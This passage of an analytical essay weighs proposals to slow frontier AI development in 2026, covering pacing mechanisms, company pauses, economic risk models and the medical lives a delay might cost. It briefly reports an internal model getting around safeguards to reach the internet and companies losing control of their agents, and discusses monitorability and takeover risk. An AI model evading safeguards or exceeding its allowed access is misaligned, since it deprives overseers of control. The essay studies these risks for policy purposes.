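A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits would rise as safety techniques improved and humans became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still follow what a model is doing (monitorability).

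Altman and Brockman would apply the limits even to perfectly aligned AI, because they think it might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In this respect their proposal is stricter than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose restrictions governments could lift once researchers had solved alignment and dealt with misuse. OpenAI's limit would still apply then, though people might be able to raise it by enhancing their own intelligence.

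They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. That preference is easy to defend if catastrophe means extinction. But if catastrophe means lost potential, never building superintelligence might be one, and the preference makes sense only if losing control would be worse. An aligned system that people could no longer understand might still create a very good future, and someone who cared only about how good the future was might prefer that to a permanent limit on AI.

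OpenAI suggests measuring capability using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 10, and one that averages one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

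Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without coming any closer to a perplexity threshold. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its own internal code. There is also no obvious human score for comparison, since people don't write by assigning a probability to every possible next word.

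Diario TI adds that the essay doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. It also gives governments no specific role. An earlier post by Altman and Pachocki was more specific on this point, calling for an international body able to slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Altman described the limits as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

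### Four ways to set the pace

Any legal slowdown requires a regulator to observe something inside AI companies. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, described four mechanisms for pacing AI. They differ greatly in what a regulator would need to observe.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What a regulator would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Work on stronger models, for a limited time | Whether large clusters of chips are training new models |
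| Minimum compute shares | How much computing power is left for capability research | How each company divides its computing power between customers, safety and other research |
| Lag on research models | Use of the newest models to build their successors | Which model did which piece of research, and when training finished |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Any work that makes the chance of catastrophe in a given month too high | A credible estimate of that chance |

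A temporary pause is probably the easiest to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Under the second mechanism, a company might have to devote at least 60 per cent of its computing power to customers and at least 20 per cent to safety, leaving at most 20 per cent for building stronger models. These figures are illustrative. Minimum shares protect customers and safety researchers while slowing frontier development. But they limit only the proportion of computing power used for capability research, so a company that doubled its stock of chips could also double that research. Companies would also have a strong incentive to describe as much research as possible as safety work.

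Amodei's waiting period is a form of the third mechanism. To enforce it, a regulator would need records of how employees and automated agents used each model. An embedded evaluator could inspect these records, but someone outside the company would see almost nothing.

A risk ceiling is the most direct mechanism because it limits the danger itself, but nobody knows how to measure that danger precisely. In Bostrom's model of testing, researchers couldn't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A useful monthly ceiling would have to be far lower than either, because even a risk of 0.1 per cent a month adds up to about 1.2 per cent in a year and almost 6 per cent in five years.

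The ceiling would also work differently for the two kinds of hazard. With a state hazard, which builds up over time, a company could stay below the monthly limit for years and still expose people to a large total risk. With a step hazard, the ceiling would block a risky advance until researchers had made it safer, which is what supporters of a conditional slowdown want.

### What the companies stopped

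Some companies have held back work without a law requiring it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up much of the company's lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. Bostrom favours this kind of pause by a single leading developer.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Business Standard reports that the pause came after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in a November essay that the pause had really hurt its competitive position, but did not say how long it lasted or which work had resumed. OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay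 in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic is delaying its next model's pretraining while smaller research projects continue. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges this research will make up for some of the lost time. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Those fixes show that people used the time, but they are little evidence of progress on alignment, and some of the problems may have been trivial.

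Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The release pause is recent, since Anthropic launched two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches.

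Anthropic alone will decide when pretraining of its next model begins. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot audit the new one. But the post also notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now has evaluators working with Anthropic and might be able to confirm the delay.

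### Objections to slowing down at all

Critics of any slowdown object that it would require too much trust in regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks the rules would protect established companies from new competitors. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which addresses the concern about competition better than the concern about officials. An agency with power to extend a waiting period could also extend it for political reasons, and each extension would make the restriction look more permanent.

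A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, patients who would have lived under a faster schedule will die during the extra year or two. Someone who thinks the risk of takeover is very low, or that companies already have enough reason to prevent accidents, could reasonably oppose a slowdown on these grounds. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that companies' existing reasons are not enough, because several lost control of their agents despite the obvious damage to their reputations.

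Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a different objection in 2023, writing in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime. That is a stronger argument against a ban than against a waiting period for a few companies. But a slowdown only in the United States would have to be short enough for American companies to keep their lead over Chinese rivals, as Amodei accepts.

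The US government has supported some oversight but not a slowdown. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration regarded Anthropic as a drag on America's lead over China. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump was sceptical, UA.News reports. Later that month the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but, according to Business Standard, neither state limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

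### Objections that the steps are too weak

Others think the proposals would leave the main danger in place. On the day Amodei published his outline, Representative Greg Casar said that lawmakers "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to impose such a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Common Dreams describes the bill as a permanent ban, which would go further than the draft treaty.

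In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. A careless developer could write a risk report that met the law's requirements and revealed little. Leading labs also already test their models before release. He adds that embedded evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

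thezvi also identifies a gap in Amodei's case against stopping. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI would bring great benefits, and because he thinks developers can build it safely. The first reason would not apply if every country stopped. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and to explain why he believes safe development is possible. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind.

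A more basic problem is that the delays are short. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. To return to the earlier pace through pauses alone, the company would have to stop for about six months of every year. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay is therefore a real commercial sacrifice, but it is only about an eighth of the shorter delay he said could greatly reduce the risk.

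The waiting period might not provide enough extra time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that in the AI Futures Project's model a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with an AI model only slightly behind the newest. If that is roughly right, Amodei's extra year or two would require a much longer wait, or other restrictions as well.

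## How much safety does extra time buy?

A delay of a year or two lowers the risk of a takeover only if people use it to make later systems safer. It can even add risk if the danger comes from having powerful AI in the world rather than from building the next, more powerful system, because the delay prolongs exposure to the AI that already exists.

### Danger per month and danger per step

State hazard grows with time because a model in use has some chance each month of acting disastrously against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance because nobody yet knows a stronger model's properties, and waiting a year to train it doesn't by itself make it safer. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*. Ord calls step hazard "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out.

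Suppose five advances separate today's models from superintelligence. Each advance adds a hazard of 2 per cent, and each month of using the current models adds 0.2 per cent. If each advance takes six months, the five advances add 10 per cent and the 30 months of use add 6, for a total hazard of 16 per cent. A total hazard *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), here about 15 per cent. If each advance takes a year instead, the hazard from use doubles to 12 per cent and the hazard from the advances stays at 10, so the probability rises to about 20 per cent. The slower schedule is safer only if people use the extra 30 months to reduce the hazards. If they halve both, the probability falls to about 10 per cent.

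### When faster progress is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people concerned about humanity's survival should usually favour faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology *A*. Total risk is then ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA, where Ȧ is the speed of progress, so passing through a range of technology levels twice as fast halves the risk incurred there.

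If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe happens eventually at any speed. If it does fall, faster progress brings the safe period closer. In one example, suddenly gaining ten years of progress when the risk is 0.1 per cent a year raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 to 65.7 per cent. One economic argument for expecting the risk to fall is that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety.

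Stopping for ever is the worst choice in this model, because a constant risk eventually destroys any civilisation. A permanent ban on advanced AI could therefore cause catastrophe even under the extinction definition, if AI would have removed other dangers. But the damage would come slowly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a civilisation stuck at a low level of risk might outlast one that rushed into higher risk.

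Faster progress can raise or lower the total risk from step hazard. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly danger, the danger lasts half as long and the total doesn't change. Faster progress is safer if the yearly danger less than doubles, and riskier if it more than doubles, perhaps because safety staff can't keep up. A good policy response can make speed safer in more cases, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this effect because they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for disease, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

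In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a qualification to this. If danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, there can be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as any state risk exists. The blogger infers that pausing "merely increases exposure time".

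That conclusion doesn't follow for a pause on AI, because the main result is about speeding up or slowing down every technology together, whereas a pause would hold back frontier AI while alignment research continued. The 2024 version includes an example of uneven progress, in which yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as people develop better safety tools. If technology speeds up and the safety tools don't, the chance of long-term survival can drop to zero. A pause on AI alone would do the reverse, slowing technology while safety tools kept improving.

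Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and that slowing down could reduce total risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough. Someone who thinks governments are neglecting AI risk that badly can accept the model and still want a pause. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, a reader asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when debates about AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100. The timescale is a difficulty because growing wealth has little time to make governments more careful if superintelligence is a few years away.

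### A stock of safety knowledge

The effect of a pause therefore depends on how much safety research achieves during it. This is the central unknown in the economist Gan's (2026) model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. At full speed, an AI company devotes 45 per cent of its computing power (compute) to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months, and stronger AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. The model covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control, including takeovers that people survive.

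Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here *F* is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and every later one, but nobody knows how much a month of research adds to *S*.

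Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models that regime as a year's pause at the start. In this model, the forecasts hold only if each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity.

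So the 8.3 per cent is derived from the forecasters' judgment. They expected a slowdown to help a great deal, and Gan calculated how productive research would have to be for that to happen. Citing the model as evidence that slowdowns work would be circular. The model is more useful for showing what happens if research is less productive than the forecasters implied.

### Limiting risk and delay together

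Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly hazard stays below a ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to stop a rival from overtaking. In the main scenario, the ceiling is about 4.9 per cent a month for three leading companies combined.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. Researchers have 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If productivity is below about 57% of the fitted value (17.2/30), no rule can keep the hazard within the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

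Gan also describes a plan that works if research is somewhat more productive than that. The company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50, and safety research gets the rest. The company can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

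Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, but they would get no service for the first 30 months. Few companies could survive that long without revenue unless a government paid them. If a regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent over five years. The chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity would again be about 8 per cent.

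The ceiling alone guarantees little safety. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 4.9 per cent a month for 30 months would give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk in Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Many forecasters would also reject the 75 per cent starting figure. Gan cites a group that put the chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent. The 0.57 and 0.69 limits stay the same at a lower starting risk only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling could meet it more easily.

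If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level. A 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points. Gan also tries ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting each rule to fit the version.

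| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe across the ten versions |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with research compute moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Lag on the models used for research | From a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | From a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |

The first two rules are more reliable because they move compute into safety research early. Amodei's proposed waiting period is far shorter than the lag in Gan's model, so any harm or benefit from it would probably be much smaller.

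Some of the benefit doesn't require delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with the same starting judgments, finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, without delaying development, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Supporters of a pause should therefore compare it with a large increase in safety research at full speed, as well as with carrying on as now.

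### Pausing early or late

A month's pause is worth the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of waiting. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge, the hazard ahead is 1.39 and waiting adds only 0.002, so the month removes about 0.117 of total hazard. By month 16 of 18, a pause does more harm than good. The current model is already dangerous, and not much hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. (This leaves out the effect of compute that accumulates during a pause.)

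Gan assumes that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, to allow for Bostrom's safety windfall from studying the real system. He also considers that half of what researchers learn from early models may be useless for the final ones. The table shows the chance of catastrophe after a year's pause, assuming it is 75 per cent without one.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
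|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In these cases, waiting makes a noticeable difference only if late research is more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is three percentage points. Bostrom's example implies a much larger gain, with research more than 20 times as productive for the first few months after the system exists. The case for a late pause depends on a gain closer to Bostrom's than to Gan's, and neither figure comes from data.

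Late research, however productive, can't undo risks already taken. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, the regulator also caps the hazard at 15 per cent a month. A year's pause then keeps the hazard below the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers don't learn enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already passed the cap. Regulators would have to recognise a window of little more than two months while capabilities were improving faster than ever.

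Bostrom also worries that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and be less willing to pause when it mattered. One critic of his paper replies that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but is unlikely to be true of one in 2026.

### What is known about productivity

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, as Gan acknowledges. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He is in a good position to know, though he runs a company that benefits if people believe it. Even if he is right, research that is ten times as productive could still be too slow.

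The companies' pauses in 2026 have produced more evidence of effort than of results. Anthropic's security fixes probably reduce state hazard, since they should make it harder for a model to escape or for an outsider to steal it. Researchers would learn more about alignment by running the same tests of dangerous behaviour before and after a pause, then checking whether any improvements carried over to a stronger model.

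Automated alignment research could make a pause much more valuable, because thousands of automated researchers could work during it. The number of experiments they run would be a poor measure of progress, because Gan's *S* rises only if the findings make later models safer. People would also need some way to check those findings. The same systems could speed up capability research, and the companion paper notes that legitimate safety research can itself advance capability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing down but rejects the idea that researchers should more or less give up on technical safety in the meantime. It argues that working out how to make automated alignment researchers safe is well worth the effort, even if alignment is hard.

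Progress could also reverse if people became less able to monitor what models are doing. Safety methods that depend on following a model's reasoning would stop working on models whose reasoning nobody could follow. In Gan's terms, part of the stock of knowledge would disappear. If half of it disappeared by the end of the 18 months, the plan to learn first would require research productivity above the fitted value, rather than 0.69 of it. That is a good reason for OpenAI to make monitorability the main test at its first proposed threshold. A pause that produced excellent tools for monitoring today's models might add little safety if the next models made those tools obsolete.

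### Would five years make much difference?

One supporter of a five-year pause thinks it could cut existential risk by about half, perhaps more, if it were well timed, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, though he admits he has said little to justify this.

Gan's formula helps show how far apart these positions are. If we ignore the danger of waiting, research would have to remove about 1.1 per cent of the remaining hazard each month to halve it in five years. That is less than a seventh of the fitted productivity, which would halve the hazard in about eight months. If "tiny" means cutting the hazard by a twentieth over the same five years, Barnett's position implies about a hundredth of the fitted productivity.

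People who expect research to progress slowly can still favor a pause. Scher and colleagues also doubt that five years would be enough, so they want a longer halt. They and Barnett can agree that progress would be slow and still recommend opposite policies, because they disagree about how dangerous it would be to continue and what people would lose by waiting.

Halving the risk in five years seems plausible if companies spend heavily on safety and researchers have models similar enough to the dangerous ones. The required rate of progress is modest, and safety research starts from a small share of compute in Gan's scenario. But if the hardest problems appear only in systems far beyond today's, researchers could achieve very little in five more years with weaker models, and no measurements so far rule that out.

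The supporter of a five-year pause also allows for roughly a 1 per cent chance each year of an outside shock, such as a war or pandemic, that leaves AI development under worse governance. That is about a 5 per cent chance over five years. If the pause would otherwise cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, even a shock that returned it to 20 per cent would reduce the ten-point benefit by only about half a percentage point on average.

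## How many lives would a delay cost?

The lives lost to a delay are those of people who die because it held up a treatment that would have saved them. That may not include someone killed in a war, and it doesn't include someone whose country couldn't have afforded the cure. Worldwide, 62 million people die each year, or about 170,000 a day, but a year's delay would cause that many deaths only if superintelligence stopped every death from the day it arrived.

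Annual deaths are rising as the world's population ages. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which uses UN projections, gives about 63 million deaths for 2025 and 123 million for 2100. The UN (2024) projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or older, up from 17 per cent in 1995. Curing one disease in an 85-year-old may add only a few years before another kills them, whereas a treatment for ageing might add decades. Bostrom's life-expectancy model counts years of life because a count of deaths would miss this difference.

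### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. These systems would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and directing robots or human staff to run them.

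Amodei thinks that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, Amodei infers that a huge number of talented researchers working in parallel could make them at least ten times as fast.

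If he is right, doctors could prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's, and double the human lifespan to about 150. He calls these guesses and lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells, animals and people respond to experiments at their own speed.
- Data may be missing or too noisy to interpret.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
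- Laws, institutions and habits slow the use of new technology.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get round.

Because of these limits, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year. He is less worried about clinical trials. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large samples to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He allows about a year for each drug.

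His 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, so the forecast hasn't yet failed or succeeded. But companies already use AI to design drugs, which has tested parts of the argument over the past two years.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that Amodei, in an interview, confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate to 20 per cent, patients would get twice as many new drugs, but each drug would take as long to test as before. The article adds that AI needs detailed data from humans to design good drugs, and much of that data has to come from early trials.

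Drug trials take years. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) typical durations for each phase. Phase 1, which tests safety, takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, takes up to two years. Phase 3, which tests the drug in hundreds or thousands of patients, takes one to four years. Companies also need time to plan each phase and recruit patients.

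So far, most of the money has gone into designing molecules. Investors put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2023, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Some companies now simulate trials to predict which drugs will fail. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave journalists its predictions for several major trials in advance, and five of the first six were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. A reliable simulation could save a lot of money and spare patients useless drugs, but regulators would still want human trials of the drugs that passed.

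A reader of Asimov Press replied that the bottlenecks of today's trials may not matter much if a century of progress happens in 5 to 10 years. That is possible, since a superintelligence might invent much better ways to test drugs. But regulators would first have to learn whether the new methods predict what happens in people, which would take time.

Slowed ageing would be especially hard to prove. Suppose 5,000 healthy middle-aged people take a drug, another 5,000 take a placebo, and 100 of the placebo group die within five years. If the drug cut deaths by a tenth, about 90 people taking it would die, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If it halved deaths, the benefit would be obvious, which supports Amodei's point that powerful treatments are quicker to test. But even that trial wouldn't show that people could live to 150. Amodei thinks researchers need biological markers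 that reliably track ageing to see results without waiting decades, but a drug might improve the marker without slowing ageing.

After approval, companies still have to make a treatment and get it to patients. A factory can produce millions of pills, but some cell therapies require technicians to remove and alter each patient's immune cells. Amodei observes that medicine has an unusually good record of putting inventions to use, though he acknowledges that poverty and inequality will affect whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere. Tuberculosis has been curable for more than 70 years but still kills over a million people a year.

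### What human trials have found

By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The best evidence comes from two drugs, one for a deadly lung disease and one for a skin disease.

Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and has no cure. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dose, 72 to 83 per cent of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent on the placebo.

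Xu and colleagues also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 186), while the 17 on the placebo lost 20 (from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76). A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The result is promising, but it could be due to chance, and the trial was much too short to show whether patients lived longer.

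The evidence for zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much stronger. Takeda compared it with a placebo and an existing pill, apremilast, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 participants (Dermatology Times, 2026). After 16 weeks, 71 and 69 per cent of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 and 13 per cent of those taking the placebo and 32 and 30 per cent of those taking apremilast (Takeda, 2026). Serious adverse events affected 3 per cent of patients taking zasocitinib and less than 1 per cent of those taking the placebo. In a later trial, zasocitinib cleared patients' skin completely more than 2.5 times as often as a newer rival, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

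The FDA is due to decide in early 2027 whether to approve the psoriasis drug zasocitinib. The drug's success would be weak evidence of how many lives AI will save, since psoriasis seldom kills directly. It is also debatable whether AI deserves the credit. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

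Other drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it never got beyond an early trial, Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. She adds that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but might not keep this advantage in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a drug can easily be safe and still do nothing for the disease.

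AI has shortened the work that comes before clinical trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) notes that the drug rentosertib took 18 months to go from a chosen target to a molecule ready for preclinical development, compared with the usual three to four years. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* claims an average of 13 months across the company's projects. But rentosertib's phase 2 trial began in June 2023, its phase 3 trial dosed its first patient in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI expects the main results around October 2029. AI therefore saved about two years before trials, while testing in patients is expected to take more than six years.

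### What a pause would leave in use

None of these drugs depends on a stronger frontier model. Specialised tools helped design them, and a halt to frontier training wouldn't stop their trials. Most new drugs that will reach patients in the next few years are probably in trials already, so a pause starting now would have little effect on deaths at first.

Existing general-purpose models can also speed up research. Stanford researchers used thousands of AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. The agents found that drugs aimed at genes with two particular patterns of activity had been 48 per cent more likely to reach the market. This finding comes from past trials, so nobody yet knows how well it predicts future ones. If it holds, companies could use it to choose better drugs during a pause.

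Today's models can analyse data and suggest drugs, but Amodei's century of progress assumes systems that run whole research programmes and invent new tools better than any human. Nobody has shown that existing models could do that or help to slow ageing. A pause would probably delay those larger benefits while leaving researchers free to use existing models. It would lead to more deaths if it also restricted medical AI, and fewer if governments allowed data centres to use chips that run approved models but cannot train new ones.

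### A year's delay, worked through

Suppose that superintelligence would eventually prevent half of all deaths and that deaths would otherwise stay at 62 million a year. If every treatment reached everyone at once, a year's delay would lead to 31 million additional deaths, all in the first year.

A one-year delay would still result in 31 million fewer lives saved if the rollout took ten years, with the share of deaths prevented rising steadily from zero to half. The delayed rollout would save no one in the first year, when the treatments would otherwise have saved about 1.6 million people. For the next nine years it would remain a year behind and save 3.1 million fewer people each year. In the eleventh year it would save 1.6 million fewer as it caught up.

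Existing models reduce the total. The last two rows of the table assume that these models prevent a tenth of deaths with or without a pause, and that superintelligence would raise that share to half.

| Rollout of superintelligent medicine | Deaths prevented by existing models | Lives lost in first year | Lives lost in first five years | Lives lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | None | 31 million | 31 million | 31 million |
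| Over ten years | None | 1.6 million | 14 million | 31 million |
| Immediate | A tenth | 24.8 million | 24.8 million | 24.8 million |
| Over ten years | A tenth | 1.2 million | 11.2 million | 24.8 million |

A slow rollout therefore isn't a reason to think delay is harmless. It may make the loss slightly larger, because more people die each year as the population ages. If annual deaths kept rising by 0.75 million each year, roughly the present rate, the total in the second row would be about 33 million.

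Fewer lives would be lost if governments used the pause to prepare. If they spent the year building factories and improving trials, and this shortened the rollout from ten years to eight, the delay would cause no extra deaths overall. More people would die in the early years and fewer in the later ones. These preparations count in favour of a pause only if governments wouldn't have made them without one.

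The assumption that superintelligence would prevent half of deaths affects the estimate more than any of these refinements, and no evidence supports it. If superintelligence prevented 5 per cent of deaths instead, and existing models prevented none, a year's delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. The figures also assume that superintelligence goes well. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it would kill everyone, the expected loss from delaying its medical benefits would be a fifth smaller.

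### Delaying a cure and causing a death

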